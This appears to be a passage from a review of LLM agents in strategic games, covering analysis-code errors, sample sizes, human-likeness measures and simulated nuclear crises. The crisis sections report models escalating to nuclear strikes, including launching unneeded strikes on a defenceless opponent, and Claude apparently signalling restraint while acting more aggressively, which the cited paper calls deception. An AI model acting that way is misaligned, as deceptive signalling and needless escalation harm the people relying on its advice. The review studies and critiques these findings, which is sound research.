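In equilibrium, players with a 1 or 2 always bluff and those with a 3 never do, so the bluff rate is two thirds for values up to 3 and one third over all six values. The recorded rate of 0.34 was close to one third, but it covered only values up to 3 and should have been compared with two thirds. The strategy behind the old target wasn't close to equilibrium either. A best-responding opponent could have gained about 1.05 points per round against it, when a round of equilibrium play is worth only 1.375 points.

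Comparing only the overall bluffing rate can mislead researchers even when they use the right benchmark. Claude Haiku bluffed 73% of the time with values up to 3, not far from the benchmark of two thirds. But it bluffed in 50% of rounds with a 1, 82% with a 2 and 88% with a 3, almost the reverse of the equilibrium pattern. None of the five models with usable data followed that pattern.

Pechon-Elkins and Chun disclose that the corrected release still scores each claim with the old game's payoffs when estimating λ, which measures how sharply a player responds to payoffs. A single bluff rate fitted to each language model has no strategic content, yet it predicted new choices at least as well as the model based on λ.

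### Zeros and correlations from the analysis code

The first release wrongly reported that GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku stopped bluffing entirely under both reworded prompts. Both models still bluffed, and GPT-4o-mini did so about eight times as often as before. The analysis code looked for each round's data in a history field that the records for the reworded prompts didn't contain. When it found nothing, it returned a bluff rate of 0.0 instead of reporting that data were missing. Almost all the models' replies were valid, so checking only the replies would not have exposed the mistake.

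The most striking result of the first release was a correlation of −0.95 between the models' ratings in Strategic Claim and their ratings in Text-Dixit. In Text-Dixit, one player gives a clue and predicts how confident a partner will be in guessing its meaning. The researchers had interpreted the correlation as a trade-off between adversarial skill and empathy.

Part of the correlation came from the rating method, which depended on the order of the games and included games that models played against themselves. After the researchers fixed both problems, the correlation was −0.81. After they removed invalid moves, only four models had a usable rating in both games, and the correlation among them was −0.36, with a 95% interval from −0.96 to +0.85.

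Four models are too few to establish whether ratings in the two games are correlated. There are 24 ways to match the four ratings in one game with the four in the other, and a two-sided test counts at least two of them as extreme. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 2/24, or 0.083, so even a perfect correlation would not be significant at the usual 0.05 threshold. Pechon-Elkins and Chun withdrew the claim without asserting the opposite.

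The researchers had supported that claim with the auction, which was meant as a control because it requires no reasoning about a particular opponent. Auction ratings had seemed almost uncorrelated with ratings from the other games, which suggested that the games measured more than general competence. The researchers could not reproduce this result from the transcripts and withdrew that argument too.

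### How many games a comparison needs

Two models can also appear to differ because of luck. Suppose one has an Elo rating 50 points higher than the other. Its probability of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^(−50/400)) ≈ 0.572,

or 0.072 above an even chance. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far luck can move the observed win rate p̂ from the true one, p, over n independent games:

P(|p̂ − p| > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

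To keep this probability at or below 5% with ε = 0.072, the number of games must be at least

n = ln(40) / (2 × 0.072²) ≈ 355.8,

which rounds up to 356. Pechon-Elkins and Chun had 10 to 18 games per pair of models in each type of game. By the same formula, 18 games are enough only for a difference of about 264 points, and ten for about 448.

Playing 356 games limits false alarms but doesn't guarantee that researchers will detect a real difference. If the true win rate is 57.2%, the observed rate will fall below that about half the time. An ordinary significance test is less demanding than Hoeffding's inequality, and with that many games it would detect a true 50-point lead about 77% of the time.

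The researchers combined results across opponents, which gave each model more than 100 games, but the ratings still had a median standard error of 40 points. If two ratings have independent errors of that size, their difference has a standard error of about 57 points, so a 50-point lead could easily be luck.

The wording experiment had only ten games per version, enough to establish GPT-4o-mini's rise from 0.08 to 0.67 but not to show that wording had no effect on Claude Haiku. Each of Claude's rates has a standard error of about 0.05, so a real change of up to about 0.14 in either direction would fit the data. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because moves in the same game share a history, while the standard errors treat them as independent. Huynh and colleagues avoid this problem by treating each game as one observation.

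### Checks that would have caught these errors

Researchers who save every raw reply can find invented moves afterwards. Pechon-Elkins and Chun now count a move as valid only if it matches the move recovered from the raw text, and they leave a model out of a game's ratings if fewer than half its moves are valid. Reporting the share of invalid moves for each model would have made the problem with Kimi K2 obvious at once. A trial run with a dummy player that never answers would have revealed it even earlier, because the dummy would have bid perfectly in the auction.

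Ye and colleagues save the raw replies and mark whether each was readable. But their harness records a defection when a second attempt fails, and their main results don't give the share of moves recorded this way. If a bullet-list persona led to more unreadable replies, measured cooperation would fall even if the model's choices stayed the same. Nothing suggests this happened on a large scale, but publishing the share for each format would show whether it did.

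Other harnesses handle failed replies differently, and each method can distort the results. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026), a study of coordination games, asks the model once more and excludes the round if the retry also fails. This avoids inventing moves, but it overstates a model's ability if the model fails mostly in difficult rounds. The poker simulator in *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the request up to 60 times if the reply is empty or malformed. It replaces an illegal action with a call where possible and a fold otherwise, so a model that tries illegal raises would seem more cautious than it is.

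Shadarevian and colleagues measured how much errors in their own harness and rulebooks affected the models' ratings. The harness plays a random legal move when it can't read a reply, and they found a bug that could turn a legal answer into a random move. Another bug had garbled a rulebook. Dropping all 54 affected matches still in the data changed no rating by more than about 0.010 chips per game. They also compared all 50 rulebooks with the game program. In 12 of them, the text said that certain costs were settled at the end of the game, but the program deducted them immediately, and the opponent could see the deduction. The rulebook defects changed no rating by more than 0.28 chips. That is enough to reorder the top four models, whose ratings were within 0.09 of each other, but not to move a model between the strong, middling and weak groups.

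The same comparison of rules with code would have shown that Pechon-Elkins and Chun's equilibrium belonged to a different game. Calculating its exploitability under the program's own payoffs would also have shown this, since an equilibrium has zero exploitability. Either making the analysis code stop when data were missing or counting the bluffs in a few transcripts by hand would have exposed the false zeros in the wording experiment.

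Game records can't reveal errors caused by wording, because the model really did make the recorded moves. To find these errors, researchers have to rerun the game with the rules reworded and the payoffs unchanged. Ye and colleagues propose that researchers first write down their claim and what would count as preserving it, then vary the prompt and limit the claim to the conditions in which it held. They also recommend testing several model families, since testing only DeepSeek V3.2 would have missed almost all of the persona effect. Such reruns can be inexpensive, as Pechon-Elkins and Chun paid about $80 in model fees for all 1,855 games.

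## Whether the agents play as people do

A simulation without technical errors can still mislead researchers who use its agents as stand-ins for people, because people may choose differently. How closely the agents need to match people depends on the research question. Matching the average may be enough to predict how much a group will pay into a shared pot. A study of auctions needs the full distribution of bids, because the price depends on the highest ones. Other studies need agents that reproduce the difference between experts and beginners, or the way people's behaviour changes over ten rounds. The most useful agents would also predict behaviour in games that nobody has run with people yet, since researchers already have human data for the others.

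### Measuring how human a set of choices is

Two groups can have the same average but behave very differently. Suppose four people guess 10, 10, 50 and 50 in a number game, and a researcher compares them with two sets of agents.

| Group | Guesses | Average | Wasserstein distance from the people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10, 10, 50, 50 | 30 | 0 |
| Agents A | 30, 30, 30, 30 | 30 | 20 |
| Agents B | 20, 20, 60, 60 | 40 | 10 |

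The Wasserstein distance is how far, on average, someone would have to move the choices in one group to turn them into the choices of the other. For two groups of equal size n, sort both from lowest to highest, pair them off and average the gaps:

W = (1/n) Σ_i |x_i − y_i|

The A agents have exactly the same average as the people, but each agent is 20 away from its human partner, so their distance is 20. The B agents have a different average, but they form two clusters as the people do, and their distance is only 10.

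The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares how often each option occurs and ignores how far apart the options are. If P and Q are the two distributions and M is the average of the two, the divergence is

½ Σ P ln(P/M) + ½ Σ Q ln(Q/M).

It is 0 for identical distributions and 0.693 for distributions that don't overlap at all.

### Eight models in the 11–20 game

In *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024) had eight models play the 11–20 game. Each player requests an amount from 11 to 20 and receives it, plus a bonus of 20 for requesting exactly one less than the other player. Each model answered 1,000 times in separate conversations. The table compares GPT-4 with the 108 students in Arad and Rubinstein's original experiment and with the equilibrium.

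| Request | 11–14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 13% | 1% | 6% | 32% | 30% | 12% | 6% |
| Equilibrium | 0% | 25% | 25% | 20% | 15% | 10% | 5% |
| GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Most of the other models also settled on 19 or 20. GPT-3.5's choices varied more than the students' did and averaged 15.5, compared with 17.1 for the students.

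A researcher who used GPT-4 as a stand-in for the students would give players bad advice. The best reply to someone who always asks for 19 is 18, which earns 38. Against the students, asking for 18 earns 18 + 0.12 × 20 = 20.4 on average, which is less than the 17 + 0.30 × 20 = 23 from asking for 17.

Gao and colleagues then tried to make the models play more like people. They asked for step-by-step reasoning, told the models to act as a human player, translated the prompt, and added example answers. They also gave two models the original research paper to consult and fine-tuned two models on the students' choices. The table shows the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the models' choices and the students' choices.

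| Change | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.503 | 0.417 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.502 | 0.400 |
| Role of a human player | 0.503 | 0.528 |
| Prompt in Chinese | 0.565 | 0.382 |
| Examples choosing 18, 19 and 20 | 0.392 | 0.223 |
| Examples choosing 11, 12 and 13 | 0.484 | 0.578 |
| Access to the original paper | 0.128 | 0.204 |
| Fine-tuning on the students' choices | 0.015 (GPT-4o) | 0.030 |

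A player who always asked for 17, the students' favourite, would score 0.328. GPT-4 did worse than this player in every condition where it had seen neither examples nor the paper. Giving the models personas based on the age, income, education and other details of 143 real participants did not make their answers more varied.

Two results don't fit Gao and colleagues' claim that the models mostly copied the examples. After examples of 18, 19 and 20, GPT-4 averaged 12.5, and after examples of 11, 12 and 13, GPT-3.5 chose 14 every time. Fine-tuned GPT-4o is the only model whose answers the researchers couldn't statistically distinguish from the students'. But it had been trained on the same 108 student choices used in the comparison, so the match shows only that it learned those choices.

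These models date from 2023 and early 2024, and several misunderstood the rules. Claude 3 Opus, for example, sometimes expected a bonus for asking one unit more than the other player. Newer models rarely make such mistakes, so their play probably differs from people's for other reasons. The answers were also unstable. When the researchers repeated the experiment in October 2024, Claude 3 Sonnet had switched from nearly always asking for 20 to nearly always asking for 19.

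Human play can also vary between groups. The 143 new participants, recruited online in the United States, reasoned less deeply than the original students, so an agent that matched one group perfectly would not match the other.

### The right average with the wrong distribution

Agents can match people's average choice and still play differently, which is easier to see in a game with a simple solution. In *The Influence of Human-inspired Agentic Sophistication in LLM-driven Strategic Reasoners*, Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis (2025) used the two-player beauty contest, in which each player tries to guess two thirds of the average guess. Choosing 0 can't lose in this version, but only 12% of students and 38% of experts in decision-making chose it in the human data.

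The researchers tested 25 agents. One was a learning formula from economics, and the other 24 combined Claude Haiku 3.5 or the stronger Claude Sonnet 3.7 with designs of increasing complexity. A one-step agent guessed immediately, and a two-step agent first predicted the other player's guess. Some agents also received a role (expert or novice) or a full biography. Half of them had to answer three questions before guessing: what kind of situation this is, what kind of person they are, and what such a person would do.

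The most elaborate design brought Haiku's average reasoning level within 0.02 of the human average, while added complexity tended to move Sonnet's further away. The Wasserstein distances from the human guesses, on a scale of 0 to 100, do not show the same pattern.

| Design | Haiku, one step | Haiku, two steps | Sonnet, one step | Sonnet, two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No profile | 22.05 | 14.28 | 18.59 | 20.38 |
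| No profile, three questions | 16.69 | 17.51 | 19.79 | 20.88 |
| Role | 19.92 | 17.46 | 15.41 | 19.32 |
| Role, three questions | 15.05 | 17.42 | 14.38 | 18.88 |
| Biography | 22.99 | 18.37 | 16.57 | 20.33 |
| Biography, three questions | 19.08 | 16.14 | 16.24 | 20.78 |

The Haiku agent with the near-perfect average has a distance of 16.14, so its guesses would have to move by about 16 points each to match people's. It never chose 0, although 23% of people did. A much simpler Haiku agent came closer, at 14.28, and the best Sonnet agent was nearly as close, at 14.38.

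The average level is a fragile measure in this game. Trencsenyi and colleagues convert a guess into a level k by solving 50 × (2/3)^k = guess. No finite level gives a guess of 0, so the human average depends on how they treat people who made that guess, which is the best possible choice.

The researchers also checked whether the agents reproduced the gap between students and experts. The one-step agents matched the experts more closely than the students, mostly because the agents playing students reasoned too well. The two-step agents were about equally close to both groups, but this only means that their errors were similar in size, so an agent that was badly and equally wrong about both groups would also pass this check.

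In a final test, the researchers changed the range of guesses from 0–100 to 100–200. They had no human data for this version, so they assumed that people's guesses would rise by 100, which is unlikely. In the original game, a player who expects a guess of 50 takes two thirds of it and picks 33. In the new game, the same player expects 150, and two thirds of that is 100, the lowest guess allowed. One step of reasoning leads to the solution, so people would probably guess near the bottom of the range. The researchers count it against Sonnet that its guesses changed more than Haiku's, but a player who understood the new game should have changed. Sonnet also gave more guesses outside the allowed range, which is a real failure.

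### Whether stronger reasoning makes models less human

Trencsenyi and colleagues suspect that Sonnet's choices diverged from people's because it relied more on game theory. Many researchers expect stronger models in general to diverge in this way. People's choices reflect limited attention and memory, so a model that reasons better should make fewer of the mistakes it would need to copy to stand in for them.

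*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) expresses this idea as a formula. A person's choice is the classical solution plus a correction δ, which comes from the limits on human computation. A model's choice in a well-known game is the classical solution alone, because the model retrieves it from training text without meeting those limits. Reasoning models do compute, but they are limited by computing budget and context length rather than by human memory and attention, so their errors should follow a different pattern from people's. If this is right, better engineering can't make models play as people do.

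Teo cites evidence from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and both get nothing if the other refuses. Kitadai and colleagues found in 2024 that agents with higher reasoning ability played closer to the theoretical solution than to the way people play.

Other entries in the same collection contradict the formula. A model that produced only the classical solution would never cooperate in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, but GPT-3.5 cooperated 65% of the time, compared with 37% for people. It also gave more than people did in the dictator game, where one player divides a sum of money, the other has no say, and a purely selfish player gives nothing. The fifteen studies, which Teo summarises largely from their abstracts, show that models differ from people but not that they all differ in the same direction. Teo calls the direction strikingly consistent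 because the models are fairer, more cooperative or closer to equilibrium than people, but cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma is a move away from equilibrium.

The evidence that skill causes the gap between agents and people is clearer for newer models. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* compares 411 people with four models in 300-round games of rock-paper-scissors against 15 programs with exploitable patterns. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 won more often than people against the programs that followed fixed rules. People eventually reached similar win rates, but much later than the three models.

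The short program that best described people's play tracked only how often the opponent had made each move, which takes three numbers. The one for Gemini 2.5 Pro tracked how often each move followed each previous move, which takes nine, and the one for GPT-5.1 took 27. The programs for the three strong models were nearly interchangeable when used to predict one another's play, but they predicted people less well, and the program for people predicted the models less well.

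This doesn't necessarily mean that the models reason more deeply. Their prompts contained the record of the game, while people had to remember it. A person with a notepad might also track which moves follow which. The human program also describes all 411 people at once, so it could miss more detailed tracking by the best players.

The fourth model, GPT-OSS 120B, played worse than people but was no more like them in other respects. Its program tracked the opponent with three numbers, as the human one did, but predicted the other players poorly. The model's win rate also fell as the game went on, while people's rose. Better reasoning widens the gap between a model and people when the model differs by playing better, and narrows it when the model differs by making mistakes that people don't make.

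### Equal scores from different behaviour

A model that scores the same as people may still play differently. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), groups of three traded coloured chips over nine turns. A green chip was worth $0.50 to everyone, while each player had private values for the other colours. The researchers ran the same games with 216 people, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and programs that updated their estimates of the other players' values and made the most profitable offer.

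GPT-4o groups created about as much total value as human groups, and Gemini groups created less. But people tended to offer about as many chips as they asked for, while the models often offered more, sometimes five chips for one. Many of the models' offers would have earned the proposer little or lost it money, and the other players usually accepted them.

Total value doesn't reflect this difference. Suppose Ann values a red chip at $0.30, Ben values it at $0.80, and both value a green chip at $0.50. If Ben trades two green chips for two red ones, Ann gains $0.40 and Ben gains $0.60. If he gives three green chips instead, Ann gains $0.90 and Ben gains $0.10. The total is $1 either way, because it depends only on how many red chips go from Ann to Ben. GPT-4o might therefore give a researcher a good estimate of the total gains from trade in a market, but probably not a good prediction of prices.

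Qian and colleagues also built agents that drafted several offers and deliberated more before choosing one. These agents earned about as much as the ordinary ones and traded similarly, so the extra reasoning didn't make them more or less human. Both models date from 2024.

### Change over rounds and spread between players

In repeated public goods games, people usually start by contributing about half of what they have and then give less each round. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) tested whether models do the same. The paper is an unfinished draft by one independent researcher and covers only Qwen 2.5, an older family of open models, in six sizes, so it deserves less weight than the studies above.

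Four players each received 20 tokens per round for ten rounds and could contribute them to a shared pot. Every token in the pot paid each player 0.4 tokens. People's contributions fell by an average of 0.91 tokens per round, while the models' contributions rose by 0.13 to 0.24 tokens per round at every model size. The rise may be specific to the Qwen models or the set-up, since the models Huynh and colleagues tested in a similar game contributed less over time.

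Teo concludes that larger models move towards equilibrium and away from people, but some of the draft's figures suggest the opposite. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, made contributions closest to people's, with a Wasserstein distance of 4.5 tokens, compared with 6.5 for the 7-billion-parameter model. It was also the only size that responded to others as strongly as people do. For each extra token the others gave on average, it gave 0.47 to 0.70 tokens more, compared with 0.5 to 0.7 for people who cooperate conditionally.

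The more useful finding is that the largest model's guesses varied less than people's. In the standard beauty contest, it answered 44.4 at every temperature. That is two thirds of two thirds of 100, so it probably took the same two steps of reasoning from the same starting point each time. People's guesses have a similar average, 36.7, but they spread over several levels of reasoning.

Raising the temperature usually only widened the spread around a single answer. Mixing agents with different settings worked better, raising a measure of relative spread from 0.109 to 0.179, close to the human value of 0.200. This suggests that researchers who want to reproduce the distribution of human answers should use a mix of different agents instead of asking one agent many times.

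### Why a match with published data may be recall

A model that has read the results of an experiment can reproduce them even if it can't predict how people behave. When Gao and colleagues gave GPT-4 the paper with the students' choices, its divergence on the same game dropped from 0.503 to 0.128.

The researchers also asked each model to state the rules of two games, 100 times each. The models stated the beauty contest's rules correctly in 75% to 100% of attempts, but almost never stated the 11–20 game's rules correctly. This may help explain why earlier studies found that models matched or exceeded human reasoning in the beauty contest, while the models in this study fell short of human reasoning in the 11–20 game. But a model that can't state a game's rules may still have learned something from results of the game.

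Many apparent successes are open to the objection that the model may have seen the human results in training. Foster's models chose the top row of the lopsided matching pennies game almost exactly as often as people did, but the human figure was published in 2001. A convincing test needs human data collected after the model was trained.

### Calibrating agents on one game and testing them on others

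In *General Social Agents*, Manning and Horton (2025) ran such a test. They start from the problem that, for almost any set of human data, there is some prompt that makes an agent match it. For example, suppose people who have $20 to share with a stranger give away between $6 and $9. An agent told to offer between $6 and $9 matches them perfectly, but it can't follow that instruction when there is only $5 to share. An agent told to be self-interested but fair might match people in both cases. More data from the $20 game can't distinguish these prompts, so the test has to use a different game.

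For the 11–20 game, the researchers wrote ten prompts based on level-k reasoning. Most told GPT-4o that it varied between certain levels, such as 1, 2 and 3. They measured the distribution of requests that each prompt produced, then searched for the mixture closest to the students' choices. If P is the human distribution, P_θ the distribution from prompt θ and d a measure of distance, they chose the weights w_θ that minimise

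d(P, Σ_θ w_θ P_θ),

where the weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. The prompt for levels 1 to 3 received 47% of the weight and the one for levels 0 to 5 received 34%. Most of the rest went to a prompt for picking low numbers at random.

They then tested the mixture, without refitting it, on two other versions of the game that Arad and Rubinstein had run. In the costless version, any request below 20 guarantees 17 units and can still win the bonus. In the cycle version, a request of 20 also wins the bonus against a request of 11. The table shows the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly the agents' distribution predicts people's choices and is 0 for a perfect match.

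| Agents | Basic (used for fitting) | Costless | Cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without instructions | 2.7 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Mixture of level-k prompts | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.28 |

GPT-4o without instructions scores better in the new versions only because people moved towards its favourite answer. It asks for 19 nearly every time, and the share of people who did so rose from 12% in the basic game to 40% and 47%. (Gao and colleagues write that people's choices did not change significantly in the costless version, but a rise from 12% of 108 people to 40% of 53 is too large to be chance.)

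Prompts without a relevant theory failed. When the researchers fitted a mixture of historical figures, Julius Caesar got 89% of the weight, and the agents were hardly better than GPT-4o without instructions. Ten agents that each always picked one particular number matched people's choices in the basic game perfectly, because each agent's weight could be set to the percentage of people who picked its number. But they did worse than GPT-4o without instructions in the other two versions.

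The two extra versions are a weak test by themselves. Their results appeared in the same 2012 paper as the basic game, so GPT-4o may have been trained on them. Arad and Rubinstein had also concluded that their subjects were a mix of levels 0 to 3 and random choosers, which is close to the mixture that won.

Manning and Horton therefore designed four new games with smaller ranges of numbers and registered their predictions before recruiting 1,000 people, 955 of whom passed a validation check and played. The mixture's prediction error was 53% to 73% lower than that of GPT-4o without instructions. In some of the games, the mixture also predicted the new players' choices better than the original students' choices did. In the new basic game, which used numbers from 1 to 10, players most often chose 8. That corresponds to 18 in the original game, where the students most often chose 17.

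Their largest test used a computer-generated collection of 883,320 games that varied the range of numbers, the bonus and the way players were paid. Some were cooperative, some were zero-sum, and many had a dominant strategy. The researchers drew 1,500 games at random and had 4,500 people play one each. On average, the agents gave people's choices 1.54 times as much probability as GPT-4o without instructions did, for example 31% instead of 20%. They also predicted the choices better than the cognitive hierarchy model (1.48 times) and the Nash equilibrium (1.38 times).

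This is the strongest evidence so far that language model agents can predict people in games that are new to both. Because the 1,500 games were a random sample, the result should hold for the rest of the collection, but not necessarily for a negotiation or a poker game. Each game had three players, which is enough to show that the predictions are better on average but too few to show whether the agents match the full distribution of choices in any one game. The test covers only people's initial choices, not how they learn over rounds. Both researchers have a financial interest in Expected Parrot, a company whose software runs such simulations, but they registered their predictions in advance, which limits how much that interest could affect the result.

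The agents' success also doesn't mean that GPT-4o reasons like a person. Without instructions, it gave nearly the same answer every time. The human-like variety in the agents' answers came from the prompts and weights, while the model worked out what a player at a given level would do under rules it had never seen.

Training on human behaviour is another way to calibrate an agent. Centaur is a version of Llama 3.1 fine-tuned on data from many psychology experiments. Gao and colleagues had it play the 11–20 game and counted the result as a failure because its choices still differed significantly from the students'. But its divergence was 0.201, less than half of GPT-4's and well below the 0.328 for always asking for 17. Its explanations were less convincing. In one, it expected the other player to ask for 18 and asked for 19 to win the bonus, but the bonus goes to a player who asks for exactly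 one less than the other.

These results weaken the claim that skill and human likeness must conflict. A strong model may play unlike people without instructions, but it needs skill to follow an instruction such as "think two steps ahead" in an unfamiliar game. The newer models that Zhang and Sarkar tested can mostly carry out a stated number of steps, so they might make better stand-ins for people than GPT-4o. But a reasoning model told to vary between levels 1 and 3 could reason its way to the same level every time, and the researcher would then have to assign each agent its own level to restore the variation. Manning and Horton's game experiments used only GPT-4o, so they don't show which would happen.

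## What simulated crises and markets can show about strategic reasoning

In the 11–20 game, a researcher can calculate the best reply to any opponent and check whether an agent found it. This is rarely possible in simulated crises and markets, which can last for dozens or hundreds of rounds and offer many possible actions. Most have no known solution, so researchers infer an agent's strategy from its results and from the plans or public statements it often writes.

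An agent's wins and its written reasoning can both mislead. An agent can win by following a rule that ignores its rivals, such as always making the most aggressive move. It can also write about a rival's intentions only because the prompt asked it to. One way to check is to find the simplest rule that would have produced the same result, then test the agent in situations where that rule and reasoning about rivals would lead to different actions.

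### A nuclear crisis game

In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in a crisis game. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in total.

Both players move at the same time, and each turn has three steps. Each player first assesses the situation, including how far it can trust its opponent. It then forecasts the opponent's next action. Finally, it publicly signals what it intends to do and privately chooses an action, which need not match the signal.

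The 30 possible actions range from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. Each has a value that the players don't see. Returning to the starting line is worth 0, all-out conventional war 100, a limited nuclear strike 450, a threat to destroy cities 850, and strategic nuclear war 1,000. The eight concessions have negative values. The player whose action has the higher value gains territory, with larger gains for larger gaps, and a lead of 5 points wins the game. Nuclear-level actions carry a 5% to 15% risk of an accident, in which the program raises the action by one to three steps and tells only the player who chose it.

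The harness supplies the players' memory. Each prompt lists the opponent's signals and actions from the last five turns and labels large mismatches between them. If the opponent took a nuclear-level action far beyond its signal, the event stays in the prompt for longer, with a weight that falls by about 15% per turn, to about half after four turns.

In the table, wins exclude a model's games against copies of itself, and the last three columns give the share of each model's 14 games in which it reached each level.

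| Model | Wins, no deadline | Wins, deadline | 450 or higher | 850 or higher | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | 36% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | 29% | 7% |

Only Gemini chose strategic nuclear war deliberately, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice because accidents raised its choices of 725 and 950.

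Payne reports tactical nuclear use, defined as any action worth 450 or more, in 95% of the games. That count includes the threats at 850 and 950, which are not strikes. Counting by game also makes actions at this level look more common than they were. Of about 650 choices, 28 made before a game's final turn were worth 450 or more. Final turns could add at most 42 more, so between 4% and 11% of all choices were at this level.

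No model ever chose a concession. Payne finds this alarming and suggests that training may make it hard for models to concede. But under the game's rules, a player who concedes loses territory unless the opponent concedes at least as much, so refusing to concede may be sensible.

A player can also win under these rules without predicting its opponent's moves. A program that made one limited nuclear strike and then threatened cities every turn would gain ground against any opponent who chose a lower action. The tournament included no such program, so it is unclear how much of Claude's success required reasoning about its rivals.

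Opponents seldom backed down after nuclear threats. They de-escalated after 25% of the 268 actions at the level of nuclear signalling or above. For actions worth 450 or more, the paper gives 18% in its main text and 14% in an appendix. *Shall we play a game?*, Payne's (2026) blog post about the study, applies the 25% figure to tactical strikes alone. The paper doesn't report how often opponents de-escalated after non-nuclear actions, so we can't tell from these figures how much the threats achieved.

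### Did the deadline change GPT-5.2?

GPT-5.2's average action was 78 in games without a deadline and 200 in games with one. Payne suggests that training on human feedback made the model reluctant to escalate, and that the prospect of certain defeat overcame this reluctance. GPT-5.2's text supports the second claim. On the last turn of one game, it wrote that it was behind, had no more turns to recover, and would certainly lose unless it escalated.

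But the games with deadlines also had different storylines. According to one prompt, the opponent was preparing a nuclear attack and success "requires decisive nuclear action". According to another, the regime would be destroyed if it lost and "all options must be considered". Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the scenario. Running each scenario with and without a deadline would separate the two.

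GPT-5.2 could show even a pure deadline effect without modelling its opponent, by following the rule "if behind near the end, choose something much stronger". To test whether it does more, a researcher could stop a game just before the deadline and change only the opponent's recorded behaviour. If GPT-5.2 reasons about its opponent, it should respond differently to one that has always matched its escalations than to one that has always backed down.

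### What the models' writing reveals

The models wrote about 780,000 words according to the paper, or 760,000 according to the blog post. Payne uses this text as evidence that they deceive, think about what their rivals believe, and reflect on their own abilities without being told to. But the prompts include direct questions about most of this. Each model has to assess how well its opponent predicts its moves and judges its credibility, and how good its own forecasting is.

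Some of the models' wording also comes from the prompts. GPT-5.2's description of Gemini's leadership as erratic, dramatic and dangerously tolerant of risk is presented as an example of models' insight into their opponents. But the briefing about that leader had already called him erratic, mentioned his "dramatic gestures" and rated his risk tolerance "dangerously high".

Gemini often described its unpredictability as a deliberate tool, which Payne compares to Richard Nixon's "madman" strategy. But the profile of State Beta's leader describes him as unpredictable and as deciding "with bravado", and one quotation used to illustrate Gemini's approach comes from Claude playing that leader. The role can't fully explain the difference between models, since all three played both sides, yet Gemini treated unpredictability as a strategy in 29% of turns and GPT-5.2 never did. Reporting these figures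 separately for each role would show how much the profile contributed.

The evidence for Claude's deception has a different weakness. Claude matched its signal 84% of the time when its action was worth less than 200. It went beyond its signal 70% of the time when the action was worth between 200 and 500, and 60% of the time above 500. Payne concludes that Claude deliberately built trust when little was at stake and exploited it later.

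The scoring would produce some of this pattern for any player. An action counts as matching if it is within 50 points of the signal, but the steps are much larger at the top of the scale. A player who signals a border probe (50) and launches strikes deep inside enemy territory (90) counts as matching, while one who signals a limited nuclear strike (450) and takes the next step up (575) does not. Sorting the turns by action adds to the effect, because only a high action can be far above its signal.

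Randomly reassigning Claude's signals among its own turns would show how much of the pattern comes from the scoring. Some of the pattern is probably deception, since Claude wrote in one case that its sudden escalation exploited the rival's expectation that it would show restraint.

The forecasts are a more direct test of whether the models understood their opponents. Claude's were off by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. Interpreting these errors requires a baseline, such as the error from always predicting that the opponent will repeat its last action. If a model can't beat that rule, its long assessments of the opponent have not improved its predictions.

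### Where the escalation comes from

*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a crisis game between Red and Blue, two nuclear powers with a border dispute. The players set their own goals and wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a menu. The first version ended without war, though the players carried out nuclear demonstrations. When the researchers gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, there was neither war nor a demonstration. The players used nuclear weapons only when the researchers told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms.

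League and Dawson suggest that the game's goals cause the escalation, but they ran each version only a few times and say they can't rule out other explanations. Their game differed from Payne's both in its goals and in letting players write their own moves. If players still wrote their own moves in the third version, nuclear use doesn't require a menu of moves, although a menu could make it more likely.

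Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, blame the training text. The classic works on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and governments publicly overstate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on it. Much less has been written about how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war early. This imbalance could explain a tendency that models share but not, by itself, why models trained on broadly similar text behave so differently in the same situation.

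*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) measured such differences by keeping the history and rules fixed. The model advises Alpha, which has nuclear weapons, against Beta, which has none and can't retaliate. Nine rounds have already been played, and the model chooses only the last move. In one scenario, Alpha is so far ahead that it will win without launching. With an English prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 launched in none of 30 runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 40%, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 53% and GPT-5.2 in all of them.

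The results therefore depend on the prompt as well as the model. In another test of the same scenario, Touchent told Claude Sonnet 4.6 which language to reason in. The table shows how often the model launched.

| | Told to reason in English | Told to reason in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| English prompt | 93% | 37% |
| Japanese prompt | 80% | 7% |

Adding an instruction to reason in English raised the launch rate from 40% to 93%. These launches measure how willing a model is to use a weapon it doesn't need. They are weak evidence of how well it reasons strategically, because Beta can't affect the outcome and Alpha doesn't need to predict what Beta will do.

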